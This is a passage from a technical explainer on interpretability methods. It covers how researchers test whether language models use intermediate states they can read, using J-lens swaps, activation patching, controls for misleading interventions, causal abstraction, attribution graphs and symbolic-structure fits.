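The model also had a state for "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" made 70 the top answer, the result of 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. The researchers infer that the model does the first addition outside the J-space and that only its result, 21, appears there. This kind of intervention can therefore support the claim that a model does one part of a calculation in stages, while leaving another part unexplained.

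A second experiment, on Opus 4.5, tested this without the J-lens. The researchers averaged activations over many prompts in which the first intermediate was 21 and over many in which it was some other number, then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at a single layer. This changed the answer when done around layer 71 but had no effect much earlier or later. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

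The failure in later layers would be expected if the model computes in stages. Once it has used 21 to compute 42, changing 21 comes too late to affect the answer. The depths also match those at which each number reached the top of the J-lens rankings. Nanda considers this significant support, because an artifact of the lens would be unlikely to appear in a method that doesn't use it.

### Which part of the state has the effect

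A successful J-lens swap shows that a state inside the J-space can change the answer. It doesn't show whether the model also uses information about the intermediate that is stored elsewhere in the activation, where the J-lens can't read it. This matters for opacity because the J-space accounts for only a small part of the variation in activations.

The researchers built directions for unstated intermediates by averaging activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into the part that up to 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce (the J-space part) and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance.

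They repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-hop questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Swapping the remainder succeeded 28% of the time, but most of this effect apparently passed through the J-space rather than through a second, unreadable route from the intermediate to the answer. In the mediation test in the last row, the researchers first ran each prompt normally and recorded its J-space coordinates for the intermediate. They then swapped the remainder and kept resetting those coordinates to their recorded values, so that later layers could not write the new intermediate into the J-space. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, or from about 25 questions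 to about 5.

So the model's answers to these questions depend mostly on the small readable part of its state. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a model's intermediate conclusions, but the test covers only intermediates that have a one-word name. The result also doesn't hold for every use of a concept, since researchers can swap a concept the model is plainly using without affecting some tasks.

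### Why some swaps fail

The swaps failed in 46% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and in 30% for the two larger models. In some of these trials, the model may have answered by direct computation, but a swap can also fail for several other reasons.

One reason a swap may fail is that the change was in the right direction but too small. Evidence comes from a separate test in which the researchers applied the same kind of swap to different questions about one concept. Swapping France for China, for instance, changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. In many of the failures, the expected answer moved up the model's ranking without reaching the top. These cases resemble the earlier example in which 5 of 11 points pass through the state and the answer stays at "8".

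The original concept may also have been too weak in the J-lens reading. In the same test, normal-strength swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for number words, which also had the weakest starting coordinates. The researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that don't match the vectors for the words. Numbers can evidently appear in the J-space in some tasks, as 21 and 42 did.

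Even when the right concept is present, its J-lens vector is only an approximation. Nanda expects errors in the vectors to do more damage in interventions than in readings. Suppose the model's true "spider" direction is (0.6, 0.8) but the lens gives (0, 1). The activation (3, 4) contains 5 units of "spider". Ablating the lens's direction leaves (3, 0), which still contains 1.8 units, or 36% of the original. A stronger intervention removes more of the concept but also adds more of the error. Errors matter less in a reading, because "spider" only has to score higher than other words.

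Concepts with longer names are also harder to swap with the J-lens, which has vectors only for fragments of those names. Swapping the "tch" of "Tchaikovsky" for the "beeth" of "Beethoven" doesn't change the nationality the model gives for the composer of *Swan Lake*. A swap with the template lens, which has vectors for whole words, changes the answer from Russian to German. Fragmented names can't directly explain the failures on the 50 two-hop questions, however, because all of their intermediates are single tokens.

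The model may still compute some answers directly, and an ablation on the same 50 questions gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, except those for words the model was already about to output. Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the ablation covered the widest band of layers. If 30% of the answers had come from direct routes outside the J-space, many of them should have stayed correct. But the ablation is crude. It may have removed "legs" along with "spider", which could disrupt a direct route from "webs" and "legs" to "8" as well as a staged computation that needs both "spider" and "legs".

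## How readings and interventions can mislead

### Idle intermediates in arithmetic

*Represented Is Not Computed* gives one of the clearest examples of readable states that a model does not use for its answer. It studies a small transformer trained to find the digit at place $D$ of a number $N$ in base $B$. The textbook method computes $B^D$ and then the quotient $N/B^D$. The researchers trained three copies of a ten-layer network from different random starting weights, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, and then trained linear probes for each of the method's values.

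Probes read the intermediates best at the token position of $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, so attention can bring in information about both. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, probes there scored 1.00 for $B^D$ and 0.96 for the quotient, with or without its fractional part. A linear formula on the three inputs scored only 0.25 and 0.50, so simple correlations with the inputs can't explain the probes' success. But probes on untrained copies with random weights sometimes did nearly as well, so a good part of the readability came from the architecture and the data format rather than from training.

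To test whether the network uses these values, the researchers first blocked attention from the positions that produce the answer to the position of $D$. Blocking it in every layer cut accuracy from 99.83% to 32.06%, so the output positions need information from there. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 0) left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 2 to 9 reduced accuracy to 91.04%, and in layers 1 to 9 to 35.06%. Attention in layer 1 reads a state that only one layer has processed, whereas the quotient was most readable around layer 2. This suggests that the output positions need something simpler than the quotient, but the evidence is weak because probes could already read the quotient well in earlier layers.

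Patching gave a much clearer result. The researchers had the output positions read $D$'s position from a different run and left the rest of the computation unchanged. With $N = 347$, $B = 10$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 34.7 and the answer is 4. If the output positions read the quotient there, switching to a run with $N = 582$ should change the answer to 8. Switching to a run with a different $N$ or a different $B$ never changed the answer. When the other run differed only in $D$, the network gave that run's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were evidently reading which digit to report, and nothing that depended on the quotient.

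The researchers also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone. Keeping about 20% of the candidate connections preserved 93.40% accuracy. In this reduced network, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ traveled along mostly separate routes and came together only at the output positions. The researchers did not determine what happens at the output positions, so the network might still compute something like the quotient there. They conclude that the route from the position of $D$ does not transmit the quotient that probes find at that position.

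A network can contain values it doesn't use. One possible reason is that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that are useful at the output positions may produce similar values at other positions as a by-product.

### Correct information behind a wrong answer

An internal state can also appear unused because the model answers as if it lacked the information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, on whether candidate sentences followed from given premises. The model answered yes to all 1,200 questions in a balanced set, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations classified 89.8% of the same questions correctly, even though the probe's training had left out their sentence structures.

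Part of the probe's success had little to do with logic. On an expanded set of questions, a probe limited to the candidate sentence scored 0.817, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.962 for the full probe. The limited probe could beat guessing because, for instance, negating a sentence can make it less plausible whatever the premises are. The difference between the two scores is better evidence than the full probe's score alone that the activations encode something about the premises. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained all of it.

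The information about validity in Qwen3-0.6B also has some effect on its answers. When the researchers negated the question, which reverses every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38%. The model said "no" 40 times, 32 of them for sentences that did not follow. So its rare "no" answers still depended on whether the sentence followed, even though the negated question called for the opposite answer.

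A strong default toward "yes" could produce this pattern. Write the difference between the scores for the two answers as

$$s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}} = \delta + v$$

where $\delta$ is the default and $v$ is the contribution of the information about validity. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar separation for larger Qwen models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\delta$ is 3 and $v$ is 1 for valid conclusions and −1 for invalid ones. The differences are then 4 and 2, and the model says yes both times. Accuracy is at chance, but the state moves the output on every question. Researchers who record only the answers would miss this.

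In other models, information about validity has a larger effect. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026) built vectors that separate validity from plausibility and used them to improve the models' reasoning accuracy.

Failed steering is harder to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read a state in the open model Gemma, but steering with that state could not control the model's numerical answers. The model may not use the state, or the probe's direction may be a poor way to change it. Comparing models can help a little. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to its parent category. In two Llama models, the directions both predicted the category and influenced the output, but in Qwen3 14B they had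 little influence even though they often predicted the category reasonably well. The Llama results show that the method can find influential directions, which makes the weak result for Qwen more informative, though the method may have found worse directions there.

### Patched states that never occur naturally

Researchers can learn about a model's normal workings from an intervention only if the model responds to the altered state as it normally would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this condition fails. Suppose all natural activations are pairs of numbers no more than 5 units from the origin. Both (5, 0) and (0, 5) are then natural. A patch that takes the first number from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5) produces (5, 5), which is about 7.1 units from the origin and would never occur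 on a real input.

They prove that the same thing happens for nearly any shape the set of natural activations might have, as long as researchers make enough patches. In real models, they found that three common methods, including simply adding the difference between two averages, moved states away from the natural distribution. The double-strength swap of "spider" and "ant" probably causes this drift too, since it can leave a negative amount of "spider" in the activation.

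An intervention can put a model into an internal state that ordinary inputs would not produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unnatural about the state. But if the state activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, the intervention can mislead by producing the expected answer through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a minimal example. A tiny network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output:

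$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the input to the output.

Suppose we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along a direction that mixes the first two values equally, $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$. The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from the first value, but the patch spreads it over both. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would have given the same output, but here the third value is still 1.

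The same thing can happen inside a real MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues studied prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. To find it, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired answers. They then measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

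| What the researchers patched | In an MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the relevant later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects, as one would expect if the direction carries the information. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence anything by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The most worrying result is that they could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, even though a random MLP has learned nothing about names.

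In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They also show that the check in the table's second row can reject a faithful direction. In the tiny network, one of the directions with no effect on the output is a mixture of $h_2$ and $h_3$ whose effects cancel. If we remove from the $h_3$ direction every component that has no effect on the output and patch along what is left, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

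The 1.8 figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, that part gives 5, but so does the corresponding part of the misleading direction. Either way, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the objection is sound. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden values would swap the two directions' roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components.

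The dispute over GPT-2 is partly about what counts as success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so it matters when patching one of them removes nearly half of the model's preference. They also found stronger effects on factual recall, where patches changed answers such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may do no more than switch the model to the other answer.

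### How common the problem is

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers switched them off to see which interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mainly on the planted pathways when these produced unusual values in individual units.

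Liu and Chen's results cast doubt on the practice of rejecting patched states that lie far from ordinary ones. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway, because the misleading states were often closer to natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), an interpretability library, also flags states by distance, and treats a flagged state as suspect if it has a sizeable effect. In Liu and Chen's results, the distance measure it uses was inconsistent across models and tasks.

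Their own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Record the range of values that each later MLP unit takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention while forcing every later unit to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the new answer disappears.

This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, with scores of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

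In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one grammar task, but only with a version of DAS that could not use the direction believed to be genuine. Ordinary interventions therefore seem to mislead in this way fairly rarely, though pathways that the test can't detect might be more common.

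The J-lens swaps on two-hop questions are less exposed to the problem than DAS, which searches for directions that produce the desired answer. The J-lens vectors instead come from average sensitivities over other texts. The swaps also change the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider safer than intervening inside an MLP because every update to a position passes through the residual stream.

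### Effects that interventions miss

An intervention can also make a state look unused when the model does use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for an ablation. In an invented example, "8" leads the alternatives by 6 points, 5 of which come from component A. When a researcher removes A, a later component B that normally contributes nothing contributes 4 points. The lead drops only to 5, so A appears to contribute just 1 point. If the researcher also holds B at its normal output of 0, the lead falls to 1, which shows A's full contribution.

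Redundant copies cause a similar error even when the model does not compensate for the intervention. Wu and colleagues studied the attention heads in one layer of GPT-2, which are units that each move information between positions. Patching any one head along a trained direction never produced the expected answer. Patching the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time, while patching the layer's combined attention output worked about 48% of the time. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that none carried the information. In the arithmetic network, patching the route from $D$ in layer 1 alone transferred the answer in 67.63% of cases, far fewer than patching it in every layer did.

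The chosen direction may also capture only part of the concept, so ablating a "spider" direction can leave some information about spiders in the activations. To check, researchers can train a new probe on the activations after the ablation. If it still detects the spider concept, they ablate the new probe's direction too and repeat until new probes fail. Removing many directions also damages other information, so they should compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

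A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, probes of Qwen3.5-9B for the correct answer to logic problems scored 0.98 on chains of length 16 but only 0.54, close to guessing, on chains of length 256. According to the paper, the answer might still be present at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

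### Controls and their limits

Each of these errors has a control that can expose it:

| Possible error | Control | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size would change the answer | Make equally large changes in random directions | They work about as often |
| The effect goes around the state | Hold the state's coordinates fixed and change the rest | The effect remains |
| The result depends on one kind of corruption | Replace the state with zeros, with an average and with states from several other prompts | Only one replacement has an effect |
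| The intervention works only at unnatural strengths | Increase the strength in small steps | Nothing happens within the natural range |
| The direction fits only the examples used to find it | Test it on new facts, names and wordings | Success drops sharply |
| The method would find something in any network | Repeat it on a network with random weights | It succeeds there too |
| The intervention wakes a dormant pathway | Keep later units within their usual ranges | The effect disappears |
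| Other components compensate for an ablation | Hold them at their normal outputs | A hidden effect appears |

The choice of replacement matters because each kind has its own weakness. Setting a state to zero may create an activation the model never normally produces. An average over many prompts about spiders is more natural, but it still encodes "spider". A state from the ant prompt avoids both problems but may bring in other differences between the two prompts. An effect that appears with all three replacements is unlikely to come from the weakness of any one.

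Passing one control is little evidence that an intervention would pass the others. In the tiny network, the misleading patch has a perfect dose response, since patching from an input of 2 gives 2 and patching from an input of 3 gives 3. The misleading direction in GPT-2 also worked on names and sentence templates that the researchers had left out when training it.

Some doubt remains even after all the controls, because no current test reliably detects a pathway in which every unit has an ordinary value but the combination is unnatural. Ablation results can also fit more than one account of the mechanism, since large networks often contain several routes that could each produce the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of small networks in which many incompatible explanations fitted the same behavior, and argues that researchers should test each explanation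 against explicit alternatives. For the spider prompt, a swap that passed every control would be strong evidence that the "spider" state contributes to "8", but it would not show how much of the answer comes through routes that nobody has thought to test.

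## Matching a whole algorithm to a network

Replacing 21 with 63 in the middle of a sum tests a single state. But the claim that a model follows a particular procedure implies that the model has a state for each of the procedure's intermediate values, and that changing any of these states has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value in the procedure.

### Causal abstraction

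When a network's states match an algorithm's variables in this way, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Consider a network that works out (a + b) × c. One algorithm for this task computes the sum S = a + b and then multiplies S by c. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, which is patching with a prediction from the algorithm attached:

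1. Run the network on a base problem, (2 + 3) × 4. It should answer 20.
2. Run it on a source problem, (1 + 6) × 5, and save the state that supposedly holds the sum.
3. Run the base problem again with the saved state in place of the original one.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. S becomes 7, c is still 4, and the output is 28.

If the network also answers 28, it matches the algorithm on this pair. An answer of 20 would suggest that it doesn't use the state, and an answer of 35 would suggest that the state carried the whole source problem. A network could instead multiply out the bracket and compute a × c + b × c. Transplanting its state for a × c would then give 5 + 12 = 17.

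One pair proves little, so researchers repeat the test on many. Atticus Geiger and colleagues define the score in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). For an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\,X}\big[\,N(b,s) = A(b,s)\,\big]$$

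where $X$ is the set of inputs, $N(b,s)$ is the network's output on base $b$ with the state from source $s$, and $A(b,s)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching change. The bracket is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. If a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9, there are 729 problems and 531,441 pairs, so in practice researchers usually test a random sample. Geiger and colleagues don't expect networks trained on complex tasks to score 100%, and treat a lower score as an approximate match.

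A network can answer every question correctly and still match an algorithm imperfectly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gave the right answer for all four possible inputs to a logical task. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 possible interventions produced a different output from the algorithm's. Further training on the interventions raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four inputs.

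So far this assumes that the researcher knows where the network stores the sum. Suppose the network stores S and c in two numbers, $h_1 = (S + c)/2$ and $h_2 = (S - c)/2$. The base problem gives (4.5, 0.5) and the source gives (6, 1). Transplanting either number alone gives the wrong sum and also changes the multiplier. Transplanting the first gives (6, 0.5), which stands for a sum of 6.5 and a multiplier of 5.5. The researcher instead has to compute $h_1 + h_2 = S$ and $h_1 - h_2 = c$, swap S, and convert back. The result is (5.5, 1.5), which stands for the source's sum of 7 and the base's multiplier of 4.

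This translation is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method at issue in the dispute over dormant pathways, learns such a map as a rotation of the activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) sets out the general theory, including interventions that transplant a value produced by an earlier intervention.

### Building a graph from the model

An interchange intervention requires a candidate algorithm, and for most prompts nobody has a good one. Anthropic's researchers developed a method that starts from the model instead and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

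The first step is to replace the model's MLPs, whose individual units are hard to interpret. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding an activation:

$$z_\ell = f(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ gives the strength of each feature at that layer, $f$ sets weak feature strengths to zero, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

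The model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model, and it only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer and hold the attention weights at their original values. These changes guarantee that the corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

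The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and the errors that the researchers added back. An edge shows the direct effect of one node on another, and its weight is the source's strength times the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature with strength 3 has a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature with strength 2 has a connection of 0.4, then "say Austin" receives 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. (These numbers are invented.)

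Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by only 20%, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", features for "capital" activate features for saying a capital, and both lead to features for saying "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

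The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
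- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

They also took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". Like the swap from "spider" to "ant", this shows that the answer depends on the intermediate features and that later steps can use a replacement. Replacements that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the steps this prompt triggers.

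Some of the agreement between graph and model is guaranteed by the method, because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer while they intervene, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also named and grouped the features before they saw the intervention results, which makes it harder to fit the labels to the outcome.

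### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also looked for planned rhymes in poems, and found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may lack features for the word it planned.

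The error nodes are the most direct measure of what the graph leaves out. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that something unexplained affected the answer, but not where it came from or what it represents. If much of the score for "Austin" came through error nodes, the route through "Texas" would describe only part of the computation.

The graphs also don't explain attention. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why. A graph may therefore understate a word's influence. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the first letter already given, and the graph assigned "National" almost no influence. They suspect that the word mattered mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out.

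Paths through several features in the graph are also less certain than single edges, because the original model may respond to a disturbance differently from its corrected copy, much as a curve departs from its tangent line. An indirect effect along such a path may not exist in the original model.

### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS learns a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some such restriction, and under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it under that definition, at least for interventions that use states from real inputs. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every layer has some possible state that would lead to each output.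 They also assume that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

For example, a network could compute (a + b) × c by multiplying out the bracket, without ever computing a + b. Each problem would still produce a different hidden state, so a sufficiently complicated map can pair each state with the right sum. When a researcher replaces the sum in (2 + 3) × 4 with 7, the map can send the result to any hidden state that makes the network answer 28, such as the usual state for (3 + 4) × 4. The network then passes the test, but the addition was done by the map, which is in effect a lookup table like Block's.

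Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They trained maps on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, using prompts like the one about Mary and John in the GPT-2 experiments. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

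One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such encodings in small recurrent networks. That makes the restriction reasonable, but researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, which weakens this evidence. Linear maps also did better in the Pythia experiments, where their IIA roughly followed the model's ability during training. But their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn a little of the task.

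Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A map that has memorized which state goes with which name can't match states to names that weren't in its training data. But the choice of new inputs matters, because the same maps did generalize to unseen prompts when the names had appeared in training.

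Researchers can also prefer simpler maps. As the largest model trained, maps with one or two layers became good enough, whereas only deeper maps had worked before. If a match needs a complicated map before training but only a simple one afterwards, it probably reflects something the model learned. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and the older debate about probes never settled the same question. Researchers can again check a match by trying the same kind of map on a network with random weights, which should do much worse.

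### Many explanations for one small network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to work out whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then check that the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Another is to work out whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then check that either condition holds. When both inputs are true, both intermediate values are true in the first method and false in the second, so the two methods imply different intermediate results for the network.

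The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 that were always right, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

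Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the decline leveled off after about four functions. Language models learn an enormous range of tasks, which might limit the number of explanations, but they are also vastly larger. XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases where incompatible explanations could give different outputs, and a language model has far more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who claims this has to show why.

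Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Needing one more unit than a rival also seems a poor reason to call an explanation false. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to show that whatever it omits has no effect. They also discuss a framework that requires several kinds of evidence to agree.

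Researchers could also accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which treat different quantities as basic but predict the same results. This seems fine if the goal is only to predict or change what a model does, but it works less well for finding out whether "8" rests on "spider". An explanation that includes "spider" and one that leaves it out cannot both be right about that. A sensible compromise is to rely on the intermediate conclusions that all the surviving explanations share.

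### Fitting symbols to a network's encodings

A highly constrained map that still works on new inputs would answer much of Sutter and colleagues' objection. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) come close to providing one in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, though for the narrower question of how networks encode the structure of their input.

If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. The researchers' hypothesis is that the network combines each word, or filler, with its position, or role:

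$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in the filler vector $f_i$ by every number in the role vector $r_i$, which gives a table. $W$ and $b$ turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the right size. In a small example that ignores the verb, "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). The tables for "cats chase dogs" add up to one with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), while those for "dogs chase cats" add up to one with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

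They fitted this equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. Then, in every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the variable parts of the input with the equation's output. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its usual level on every task. Unlike an unrestricted map, the equation can fail to fit. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, a version that numbered the letters from left to right fitted poorly. Another version, with 729 possible roles, did worse than the best one, which had 21, so the good fits didn't come just from having more numbers to adjust.

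To test whether GPT-OSS-20b relies on this structure, the researchers subtracted one filler–role pair from its activations and added another. Changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. They could also change a word's role, so that the model treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the success rate averaged 90.3%. When they edited only the activations at the word's own position, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving it to another role worked much less often. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over more of the input than information about the words.

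The equation might still have memorized an unrelated vector for each pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". To check, the researchers left some pairs out when fitting it. If $n$ pairs in an example are new, a method that has the words and the empty positions but no rule for combining them can only guess, with a $1/n!$ chance of success. For three new pairs that is 1 in 6. The fitted equation did substantially better than guessing on examples with several new pairs in every GPT-OSS-20b task except arithmetic.

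This is good evidence that the model encodes its input in a structured way, but not yet evidence of a procedure. The fillers in the arithmetic task are the numbers in the problem, so the fit doesn't show whether the model computes −12 on its way to −14. McCoy and colleagues also note that a good fit can include more structure than the network has, because a richer set of roles can reproduce a simpler one.

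### Comparing explanations

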